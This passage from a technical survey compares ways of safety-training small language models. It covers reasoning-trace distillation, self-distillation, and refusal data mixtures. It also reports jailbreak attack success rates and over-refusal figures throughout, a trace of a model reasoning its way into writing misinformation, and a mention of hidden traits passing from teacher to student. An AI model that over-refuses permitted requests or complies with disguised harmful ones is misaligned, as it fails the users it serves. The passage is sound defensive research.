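To choose a teacher, Shi and colleagues had several models write reasoning for 10,000 harmful requests from the pool used to build STAR-1. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on each teacher's output and tested these students on 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. Reasoning models were better teachers than conventional models told to think step by step. Among the reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter version was too weak. It sometimes answered harmful requests, and its student did worse even after a guard model removed those answers.

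Shi and colleagues attribute the result to a capability gap, in which a small student can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger teacher. But they tested only one student, and with 250 requests, an attack success rate of 10% has a margin of error of almost 4 points.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, pairing seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers themselves, but neither larger nor smaller teachers consistently produced safer students. Students that shared a base model with their teacher were not reliably safer either.

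Small teachers reduced general ability, mainly in larger students. Qwen2.5-14B lost about half its score on school mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A developer can avoid this by choosing a teacher at least as large as the student.

Reasoning also protected the smallest models less. Under PAIR, the attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, ASR fell from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B. The two students had different teachers and came from different model families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

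Many of the remaining failures seem to come from behaviour the student had before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request and found that, for many requests that had drawn a harmful answer, more than half of the samples were safe. The harmful answers also resembled the original student's behaviour more closely than the safe ones did. They therefore compared each answer's internal activations in the trained student with those in the original, and kept the answer for which the two differed most. This reduced ASR by 28% to 35% in relative terms, but it also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. Generating eight answers and running two models would be too slow for most phones.

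A developer may be able to adapt the teacher instead of replacing it. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a strong teacher's reasoning easier for a weaker student to learn from, partly by penalising unnecessary length. The method is for reasoning in general, so they would still have to check whether it improves refusals.

### Teaching a model when to reason

A student model trained only on reasoning traces will reason about every request. One student trained by Shi and colleagues wrote several paragraphs of reasoning, including a reminder to avoid discriminatory language, before concluding that a family given dessert would probably eat it. EASE therefore adds a second training stage that teaches the student to reason only about difficult requests.

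To find those requests, the team ran the original small model on 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training set. Llama Guard 3 flagged the harmful answers, and the team chose 1,500 of the requests that had caused them. The second stage used three kinds of example:

| Request | Number | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that the original model failed on | 1,500 | Reasoning, then a safe answer |
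| Plain harmful requests | 1,000 | Direct refusal |
| Ordinary requests | 1,750 | Direct answer |

The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, so its token count there shows how much it writes when the prompt is harmless.

| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | Tokens per HellaSwag answer | MMLU | GSM8K |
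|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 42.8% | 29 | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 30 | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| Reasoning on every request | 11.7% | 317 | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| EASE | 6.9% | 31 | 57.7% | 64.3% |

On a phone that generates 20 tokens per second, a 317-token answer takes about 16 seconds and a 31-token answer takes less than 2. The EASE models reasoned about roughly 80% of the WildJailbreak requests, less than 5% of the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and none of the general test questions.

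EASE clearly saves tokens, but it is less certain that it improves safety over reasoning on every request. Shi and colleagues partly credit the improvement to their choice of a smaller teacher, which implies that the students that always reasoned had a different one. EASE also trained on WildJailbreak requests, which the other methods apparently did not use, so it had already seen the tactics in that test. On DAN, a set of real jailbreaks collected online, the 1.5-billion-parameter EASE model did slightly worse than the model that always reasoned (3.5% against 2.2%). The two were almost equal on harmful requests from real chatbot conversations. At 3 billion parameters, EASE did better on both tests.

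In this experiment, the smallest model lost the least on MMLU and GSM8K, although Shi and colleagues argue that refusal training is especially harmful to small models' performance. Training on direct refusals lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by less than a point on each test. The largest drops were in the 3-billion-parameter models, with Qwen losing 2.7 points on MMLU and Llama losing 4.0 on GSM8K.

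None of the tests included borderline requests. This omission is serious because EASE's training data seems to include reasoning only for harmful requests, so the student never sees reasoning that concludes a suspicious-looking request is harmless. In one published trace, about a novelist's request for a threatening letter, the reasoning includes the possibility that the purpose might be academic but ends in a refusal because "the policy is strict". A developer could add some of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, with reasoning that ends in a helpful answer.

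### One guard model in three roles

EASE used Llama Guard 3 to filter the teacher's answers, to find the requests the small model failed on, and to judge the results. If Llama Guard misses a certain kind of harmful answer, those answers stay in the training data, the second stage doesn't correct them, and the final test doesn't count them.

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the guard removes 80 of the harmful ones. The filtered data contains 920 answers, of which 20, or 2.2%, are harmful answers that the guard classified as safe. If the student learns to give such answers at the same rate, its true ASR is 2.2%, but its ASR measured with the same guard is zero.

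The error probably doesn't account for the whole difference between EASE and direct refusals, because both methods used answers that had passed the same filter. But it makes the absolute figures unreliable, and a second judge from another developer would have been an easy check.

Llama Guard can't detect over-refusal either, because it labels a refusal as safe even when the request was harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used both Llama Guard and a search for refusal phrases on answers to XSTest's harmless questions. For one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the over-refusal rate was 0.0% according to Llama Guard and 36.0% according to the phrase search.

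### When a safe teacher makes its students less safe

A teacher's safe answers can make a student more harmful. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals in languages other than English. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. They then trained three models on its answers, which included no reasoning.

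The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese) were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers. The teacher's attack success rate (ASR) was 3.1%, lower than any student's, but all three students got worse.

| Student | ASR before | ASR after training on all answers | ASR after training on simple refusals only |
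|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be chance. Gemma got worse in every group of languages, including those with plenty of training text, so poor language skills can't explain its result. Small size doesn't fully explain it either, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also worsened by 6.8 points.

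Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. One is "boundary" answers, in which the teacher discusses a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. Students may copy the willingness to discuss the subject but not the care. A judge model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers. The other two proposed causes are that students exaggerate the teacher's occasional mistakes and that narrow training makes them forget earlier safety training.

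The last column of the table supports the first cause. With only simple refusals in the training data, Llama and Qwen became safer than at the start, and Gemma's increase was less than half as large. But this dataset was also much smaller, and the study had no random set of the same size for comparison. The evidence for exaggerated mistakes is indirect. The team did not filter the teacher's answers, so if o1-mini failed on 3.1% of the training prompts too, about 870 unsafe answers went into the data.

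Scores on GSM8K fell by 5 to 8 points, and removing the boundary answers did not restore them. Forgetting would explain the drop. The training data consisted entirely of safety prompts, whereas EASE's second stage included ordinary requests and hardly changed GSM8K scores.

When a model writes a language badly, learning to write it better can make the model more harmful. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. Training reduced that share by about 10 points, and the share of harmful answers rose by a similar amount.

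The multilingual study left out the policy, the reasoning and the filter, so it mainly shows the danger of copying unchecked answers. Some risks would remain even with all three. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks also weakens a student's refusals, and that the choice of prompt template can make this worse. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that students can pick up a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to them. A guard model that checks one answer at a time would have no reason to remove such data.

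### The model as its own teacher

Many small models give harmful answers by default but refuse when instructed to, so such a model can serve as its own teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a method called OPSA that works this way. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has just written, not on stored answers.

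The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives an extra instruction. For a harmful request, the instruction says that the only permitted action is to refuse. For a harmless one, it says to answer helpfully and without disclaimers. The student sees only the request and writes an answer. At every token, training compares the two models' predictions for what comes next and minimises

Σₜ KL( P_teacher(next token | instruction, request, answer so far) ‖ P_student(next token | request, answer so far) )

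KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. Suppose an answer can start only with "Sure" or "I". If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 5%, the divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.60) ≈ 0.70

If both models give a token a 5% probability, the divergence is zero and the student learns nothing from that token. The team averaged this formula with its reverse, which swaps the student and teacher, because the average caused less over-refusal.

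Ordinary SFT weights every token of a stored answer equally, while OPSA mostly changes the tokens on which the two models disagree. For Qwen3-0.6B, these tokens were concentrated in the first ten of an answer and included words such as "Sure" and "Here".

The teacher's next-token predictions can steer the student back towards a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer, much as safety recovery examples do. The refusals may therefore be more than a few tokens deep. This is consistent with the results of prefilling attacks, whose success rate fell from 51.2% to 2.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 37.3% to zero for Qwen3-1.7B.

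#### Comparison with an outside teacher

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SFT on SafeChain's 40,000 traces, which a 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote. They also compared it with ThinkSafe, which is SFT on safe answers that the student itself had written earlier when instructed to refuse. The table gives average ASR on three tests and average over-refusal on two.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B: ASR | Qwen3-0.6B: over-refusal | Qwen3-1.7B: ASR | Qwen3-1.7B: over-refusal | R1-Distill-1.5B: ASR | R1-Distill-1.5B: over-refusal |
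|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 1.7% | 49.2% | 0.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| SafeChain | 46.7% | 2.5% | 40.5% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 2.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 19.0% | 14.8% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 42.0% | 13.9% |
| OPSA | 15.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 11.9% | 32.3% | 6.3% |

OPSA also preserved more of Qwen3-0.6B's general ability than ThinkSafe or SafeChain did. The model averaged 51.7% on five tests of mathematics, science and programming before training, 48.0% after OPSA, 44.3% after ThinkSafe and 39.1% after SafeChain.

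These results don't show that outside teachers are worse in general. In the STAR-1 experiments, SafeChain's traces had already done much worse than 1,000 selected traces that applied a written policy. A fairer test would compare OPSA with STAR-1 or EASE on the same student.

OPSA does better than ThinkSafe on average, but not for every model and test. With OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B became much safer but refused 20.8% of the harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe. Under the PAIR attack, Qwen3-0.6B did worse with OPSA (33.8%) than with ThinkSafe (25.8%). Llama Guard again judged whether answers were harmful. WildGuard counted the over-refusals, though it tends to mistake small models' refusals for compliance.

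#### Finding an instruction that works

How well the method works depends on the teacher's instruction. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe. A short request to "refuse silently" flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers. The strictest instruction, which also ruled out educational versions and partial help, flipped 77.5%. The team trained three small models with three instructions each, and for every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers.

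The team's published figures show that over-refusal rose with the flip rate, although the team states that it did not. With Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks rose from 0.3% with the weakest instruction to 23.5% with the strictest. A developer should therefore measure both B and the flip rate for each candidate instruction.

#### Less data and different mixtures

Fu and colleagues varied the amount and mixture of data for Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-1.5B. They scored each model as 100% minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal.

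With between 10% and 100% of the SafeChain prompts, OPSA always scored higher than ThinkSafe, by an average of 6.6 points for Qwen and 7.6 for R1-Distill. A second test used a grid of 24 small training mixtures, with 8 to 128 harmful prompts and one, two, five or ten times as many harmless ones. OPSA scored higher on all 24 mixtures for Qwen, by 10.3 points on average, and on 22 of 24 for R1-Distill, by 6.2 points. Developers with only a few dozen harmful prompts can therefore still consider OPSA, although a single score can hide a shift from harmful answers to over-refusal.

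The advantage was also smaller for larger models. In the main experiment, it was 5.5 points for Qwen3 at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.1 at 1.7 billion and 0.3 at 8 billion. But the larger models had fewer errors left to remove. As a share of ThinkSafe's remaining errors, the improvement was 32%, 30% and 8% for these models, and 29% and 25% for the R1-Distill models at 1.5 billion and 8 billion. Only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 clearly gained less by this measure, so the results are weak evidence that small models are more sensitive to how they are trained.

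### Plain answers, reasoning or preference pairs?

Collecting a teacher's reasoning takes effort, which may be unnecessary if other training data works as well. In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of training on base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Plain SFT used 16,000 general requests from Alpaca and 4,000 safety requests from BeaverTails. Reasoning-based SFT added reasoning written by GPT-4o. Preference training used ORPO, a method related to DPO. ORPO combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one, and it doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

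| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B: ASR | Gemma-2-9B: over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Plain SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference pairs | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

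Preference training gave the best protection against jailbreaks, measured by ASR on WildJailbreak. Adding reasoning to SFT hardly helped against these jailbreaks, but it greatly reduced over-refusal on XSTest, especially in Gemma. Reasoning also helped against StrongREJECT requests in seven simpler forms, including role play and letter codes, where Llama's ASR fell from 34.3% with plain SFT to 6.7%.

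ORPO, a preference training method, used 11,179 safety pairs, almost three times as many safety examples as the SFT runs, and apparently no Alpaca data. Some of its advantage could come from the extra data rather than the training method.

The reasoning can also go wrong. In one published example, the Llama model reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe, then wrote the misinformation. EASE achieved a much lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak with smaller models, but this may be due in large part to its training on 1,500 jailbreaks of the same kind, whereas BeaverTails mostly contains plain requests.

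Nguyen and colleagues did not combine preference pairs with reasoning. They also did not test a small model, so the ranking of the three methods is unknown for models below 5 billion parameters.

### Choosing a teacher, or doing without one

Reasoning traces are unnecessary if the main concern is plain harmful requests. In the EASE experiments, direct refusals cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 4.8% to 1.6%, and reasoning lowered it only slightly further, to 1.0%. Short answers with a reason specific to the request would be a sensible choice here and don't slow the model down. Reasoning is more useful against jailbreaks.

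If jailbreaks matter, the developer can check whether the small model could be its own teacher by running it on a few hundred harmful requests, with and without a strict instruction to refuse, and counting how many unsafe answers become safe. That count should be divided by the number of answers that were unsafe without the instruction, not by the total number of requests, because a model that fails on 20% of requests can't improve on more than 20% of them. If the instruction corrects most failures, self-distillation is worth trying first. It avoids passing on another model's style and mistakes, but the student has to write new answers throughout training.

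An outside teacher makes more sense when the small model does not already have the behaviour. The small model may be a base model that has never learned to refuse, it may write poorly in the users' language, or the policy may contain rules it could not infer, such as what a car assistant may discuss while the car is moving.

Neither size nor safety scores reliably identify the best teacher, so a short trial is safer than a rule:

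1. Pick two or three reasoning models larger than the student, including one of about 14 billion parameters.
2. Give each the same policy and the same 1,000 requests, half harmful and half borderline.
3. Count each teacher's unsafe answers and needless refusals before filtering. A teacher that often fails at this stage may be a poor choice even if the filter removes its mistakes.
4. Remove the bad answers, cut every set to the same size, and train one copy of the student on each.
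5. Measure H, B and ASR with a judge that played no part in the filtering, and count the tokens in answers to ordinary requests.

If two students do equally well, the one that writes less is the better choice for a phone.

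## Setting the proportion of safety data and limiting its costs

Even well-written refusals can damage a model if they make up too much of its training data. A mixture usually combines ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with safe answers, and borderline requests with helpful answers. The share of refusals in published mixtures ranges from 5% to about 50%. The same mixture can raise over-refusal in one model and lower it in another, so developers have to search for one that suits their own model.

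### Training on refusals alone

Zbib and colleagues carried out such a search in Arabic, with 130 training runs on five models. Only Qwen2.5-3B counts as small. The others were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. The main test was AraSafe, a set of 12,077 requests written by people, none of which appeared in training. The harmful training requests came from BeaverTails and were machine-translated into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

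The team first trained each model on refusals alone, using 32 examples per step. Qwen2.5-3B changed as follows:

| Steps | Refusals seen | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 71.0% |
| 10 | 320 | 15.7% | 85.2% |
| 15 | 480 | 23.4% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 640 | 37.8% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 800 | 68.8% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 960 | 82.8% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 3,200 | 93.7% | 100.0% |

H improved steadily, but by step 30 the model was refusing 83% of harmless requests, which a developer tracking only H would have missed. Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost the same way. The other three models refused at least 96% of harmless requests after only 10 steps, so model family mattered more here than size.

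### Adding harmless examples

The team then mixed the refusals with general Arabic instructions and helpful answers. Each cell gives B and then H.

| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | 20% refusals | 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.0 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 35.3 / 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.8 / 92.0 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 30.6 / 96.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 26.1 / 93.5 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 35.9 / 95.5 |
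| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 17.7 / 92.4 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 28.1 / 94.7 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 8.6 / 79.0 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 14.9 / 88.2 (at 25%) |

Training Qwen2.5-3B with 5% refusals raised H by 20.9 points and B by 13.1, or about 0.6 points of B for each point of H. Increasing the share of refusals from 5% to 30% raised H by only 4.3 more points and B by another 12.7, or about 3 points of B for each point of H.

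Suppose that 1% of users' requests are harmful and the rest resemble AraSafe's harmless ones. By the break-even formula used earlier, training with 5% refusals is worthwhile if answering a harmful request does more than about 62 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Increasing refusals from 5% to 30% is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does more than about 290 times as much damage.

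Fanar needed a different mixture. With 5% refusals, its H reached only 79.0%, although its B fell by 20 points, presumably because nearly all the data showed the model helping. A larger share of refusals improved H and still left B far below its starting value.

### The share of refusals or their number?

Zbib and colleagues warn against treating these ratios as causes or copying them to other models. They tested six ratios on ALLaM but only three on most of the others, did not equalise the amount of training, and did not keep exact counts of the examples. A more general difficulty is that a developer can't change the share of refusals without also changing the number of refusals, the total number of examples, or both.

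The published checkpoints suggest that the number matters a great deal. The run with 30% refusals lasted 313 steps, which is about 10,000 examples. If the 5% mixture was the same size, it contained about 500 refusals. The comparison for Qwen2.5-3B is then:

| Training | Refusals seen | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, 15 steps | 480 | 23.4% | 90.1% |
| 30% refusals, 50 steps | about 480 | 24.6% | 93.0% |
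| 5% refusals, full run | about 500 | 22.6% | 92.0% |
| Refusals only, 30 steps | 960 | 82.8% | 100.0% |
| 30% refusals, full run | about 3,000 | 35.6% | 96.2% |

After about 500 refusals, the model scored nearly the same whatever else it had been trained on. The harmless examples mattered mainly after that, when they kept the model from moving towards refusing everything. They did little to help this model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since at a similar B, training on the mixtures gave an H only 2 or 3 points higher than training on refusals alone. General examples helped ALLaM and Fanar much more.

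### DPO, judge errors and Arabic in Latin letters

DPO after SFT moved the models in different directions. These figures are for the version in which the harmless pairs set a helpful answer against a refusal:

| Model | After SFT (B / H) | After DPO (B / H) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
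| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, pairs of two helpful answers worked about as well (B = 17.6% and H = 86.1%). This may be because the model already seldom refused those ordinary requests, so a refusal as the rejected answer would teach it little. One Llama run had a very poor result, B = 74.8%, but another run on apparently the same data in a different file order ended at 29.5%.

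Adding Llama Guard 3 to the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B lowered B to 14.8% but also lowered H to 82.4%. This is strange because a filter should only add refusals. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic.

The judge's errors were as large as some of these changes. Two annotators labelled 300 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed on 89.0% of them. On a balanced part of that sample, the judge's labels gave B = 16.7% and H = 82.0%, while the annotators' final labels gave B = 23.3% and H = 76.7%, so the judge made the models look better on both rates. Comparisons between runs are more reliable than the absolute figures if the judge makes similar errors on each run.

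The training carried over poorly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. On a separate set of 730 requests, the original Qwen2.5-3B refused 86.2% of the harmful ones in formal Arabic but only 22.9% in Arabizi. SFT raised the Arabizi figure to 34.8% and raised B from 14.6% to 19.6%. None of the five models reached an H of 90% in Arabizi, and three stayed below 55%. The lack of Arabizi in the harmful training data is a plausible cause, but the team did not test it. The judge was less accurate in Arabizi, where it agreed with people 77.5% of the time.

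### A scan on a model of 1.7 billion parameters

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a Brazilian Portuguese model that almost never refused harmful requests before safety training. They made a common mistake when they increased the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 but left the number of general examples at 200. General examples fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the mixture, and the model refused half of the harmless test requests. Raising the number of general examples to 1,700 reduced this refusal rate to 23.5%, and adding more examples of helpful answers, especially for people in a crisis, reduced it to 11.8%.

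The team then kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive requests fixed, and varied only the amount of general data. Converted from percentages to counts, the results include:

| General share | Harmful requests refused, out of 16 | Harmless requests refused, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues found the best balance when general data made up 40% to 50% of the training mix, and they recommend 40%. The fall from 11 needless refusals to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 2 to 4 easily could be. They trained only one model at each proportion and call the result exploratory. Adding general data also increased the number of training steps, because the total grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500.

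With a general share of 40% to 50%, refusals still make up 42% to 51% of the data, far more than the 30% that gave Qwen2.5-3B a B of 35.3%. Yet the finished Manacá model had H = 97.2% on 218 harmful requests and B = 9.2% on 184 harmless ones. A ratio from one project is a poor guide for another, because the tests, languages and training methods differ. Manacá also needed a larger change, since it started with almost no refusals while Qwen already refused 71% of harmful requests.

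Three attempts at DPO failed to make Manacá or its predecessor refuse harmful requests. In one, the model ranked the preferred answer higher in nearly every training pair but still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO's training score compares two supplied answers, so a model can learn to rank a refusal above a particular harmful answer without starting a refusal when it writes its own answer. Developers should therefore judge a DPO run by the answers the model writes.

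### Borderline examples and the 90:10 mixture

General examples show a model that most requests deserve an answer. Borderline examples show it which alarming-looking requests do. For the *FalseReject* dataset, Zhang and colleagues generated such requests in five steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B extracts the people, places, objects and concepts from existing harmful requests and links related ones in a graph.
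2. A generator model uses a graph to write a request that looks harmful but isn't.
3. A second model judges whether the request is really unsafe, and its comments guide the next attempt.
4. Several other models try to answer. The request goes forward only if at least one of them refuses.
5. A final model confirms that the request is harmless despite its appearance.

The result was about 15,000 training requests in 44 categories, plus 1,100 test requests that people had checked. The answers follow the format described earlier.

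The team fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples from Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset, with or without 1,300 of the new examples. When included, the new examples made up about 10% of the mixture. The table shows scores without the borderline examples and then with them.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (FalseReject) | Harmful requests handled safely (StrongREJECT) | MMLU | GSM8K |
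|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.1% → 95.6% | 92.0% → 95.5% | 40.3% → 38.2% | 39.4% → 37.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.4% → 97.1% | 94.9% → 97.4% | 30.3% → 32.3% | 23.4% → 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% → 98.7% | 98.1% → 99.0% | 39.6% → 40.7% | 38.0% → 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% → 99.2% | 99.4% → 100.0% | 68.5% → 68.6% | 68.6% → 72.6% |

Over-refusal fell sharply at every size, with no loss of safety. Models trained on the general data alone handled most harmful requests safely, so that data evidently already contained refusals. A developer whose general data has no refusals would have to add some.

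The first column makes the method look better than it is because it counts partial answers, which the training data teaches models to give, as successes. The test requests also come from the same generator as the training requests. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 53.3% to 77.5%. The published OR-Bench figures for the two smallest models are identical, probably because of a misprint.

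Borderline examples can also teach caution. When the general data consisted of reasoning problems, Llama-3.2-1B handled only 43.3% of AdvBench's harmful requests safely. Adding 1,300 borderline requests with reasoning raised this to 99.2%, although the added data was designed to contain no truly harmful requests. The model apparently learned from the answers, which explain what would be unsafe.

The benefit can be very local. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusals on political requests, added harmless requests that closely matched the ones to refuse. It reports that over-refusal near the boundary between the two fell by 48 points for a Qwen model and 53 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points and XSTest results hardly changed. This trade-off is far better than the one Qwen2.5-3B would get in Arabic by cutting refusals from 30% to 5%, but it requires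 matching examples for every subject that matters. In Li and colleagues' experiments on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, combining harmful and borderline requests also gave a better balance than using either kind alone.

### Do smaller models need a different mixture?

In 2024, Meta reported that its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. The larger model was better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. Meta used different data mixtures for different model sizes. The tests were internal, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

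Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) later studied much smaller models in *ThinkSafe*, training Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same safety datasets. These included a set of direct refusals without reasoning, and STAR-1. The table shows results for the three smallest models. Reasoning is their average score on four mathematics and science tests.

| Size and training | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Harmful answers (StrongREJECT) | Reasoning |
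|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion: none | 5.2% | 66.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.6 billion: direct refusals | 83.6% | 11.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.6 billion: STAR-1 | 22.4% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| 1.7 billion: none | 1.2% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| 1.7 billion: direct refusals | 61.6% | 5.8% | 64.0% |
| 1.7 billion: STAR-1 | 10.8% | 7.7% | 65.0% |
| 4 billion: none | 0.8% | 8.3% | 74.5% |
| 4 billion: direct refusals | 32.0% | 3.2% | 74.3% |
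| 4 billion: STAR-1 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 74.6% |

With either dataset, the smaller models refused more harmless requests and still gave more harmful answers. The Arabic study had similar results. With 5% refusals, the two Qwen2.5 models had the same H, but B was almost 4 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

This is also close to a direct test of whether small models depend more on well-chosen data. Direct refusals caused more over-refusal than STAR-1, and the gap grew from 25 points at 4 billion parameters to 61 at 0.6 billion, which fits this idea. But direct refusals also prevented more harmful answers. When Lee and colleagues averaged three rates of harmful answers with over-refusal, the gap between the two datasets was 5.8 points at 4 billion parameters, 9.8 at 1.7 billion and only 2.0 at 0.6 billion. The evidence therefore supports only the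 narrower claim that a poor dataset causes more over-refusal in a smaller model.

Given the later evidence, a developer who trains a small model on more refusals because of Meta's finding would be wise to add borderline examples at the same time.

### Lost knowledge, lost reasoning and refusals

Researchers often call the cost of safety training a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as

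safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

when the score falls, and zero otherwise. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the broader idea of an alignment tax dates from 2021, and one later study found that shorter reasoning traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

A lower score can mean that the model has lost knowledge, reasons less well, or has refused some of the questions. If a model refuses a share r of the test questions, then

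measured score = (1 − r) × accuracy on the questions it answers

If a model with 70% accuracy starts refusing one question in ten, its score will drop to 63% even if it has lost no knowledge, assuming the refused questions are of average difficulty.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found this kind of split between tests in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They built a dataset called Egida and ran DPO on harmful requests that the model being trained had answered unsafely, using another model's safe answer as the preferred response. Most of the safety gain came from the first 2,000 pairs. Beyond that point, Llama-3.1-70B began refusing many more harmless requests, and its scores fell sharply on open-ended questions but held steady on multiple-choice ones. The open-ended score was ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, so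 refusals and changes of style both lower it.

The team then trained two models on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's open-ended scores started dropping at 10,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, it refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's full set and 70% of its hard subset. Qwen2.5-72B's refusals stayed stable, but its multiple-choice score fell by around 10% with 100,000 pairs. The larger sets also included unlabelled data from other sources, so their size may not be the only cause of these changes. None of the models had fewer than 7 billion parameters.

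Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into DPO data, although most of the evidence from SFT supports doing so. Their advice may suit a few thousand pairs and a model that already answers harmless requests well. But their 8-billion-parameter model's refusals after training on the larger sets show that following the advice with much more data is risky.

*ThinkSafe* reports a clearer case of lost reasoning, in which training on SafeChain's traces lowered Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning average from 45.0% to 39.9%. The trained model refused none of XSTest's harmless questions, so refusals are an unlikely cause. The 4-billion-parameter model lost only half a point. In EASE, however, refusal training harmed the smallest model least, so smaller models don't always lose more.

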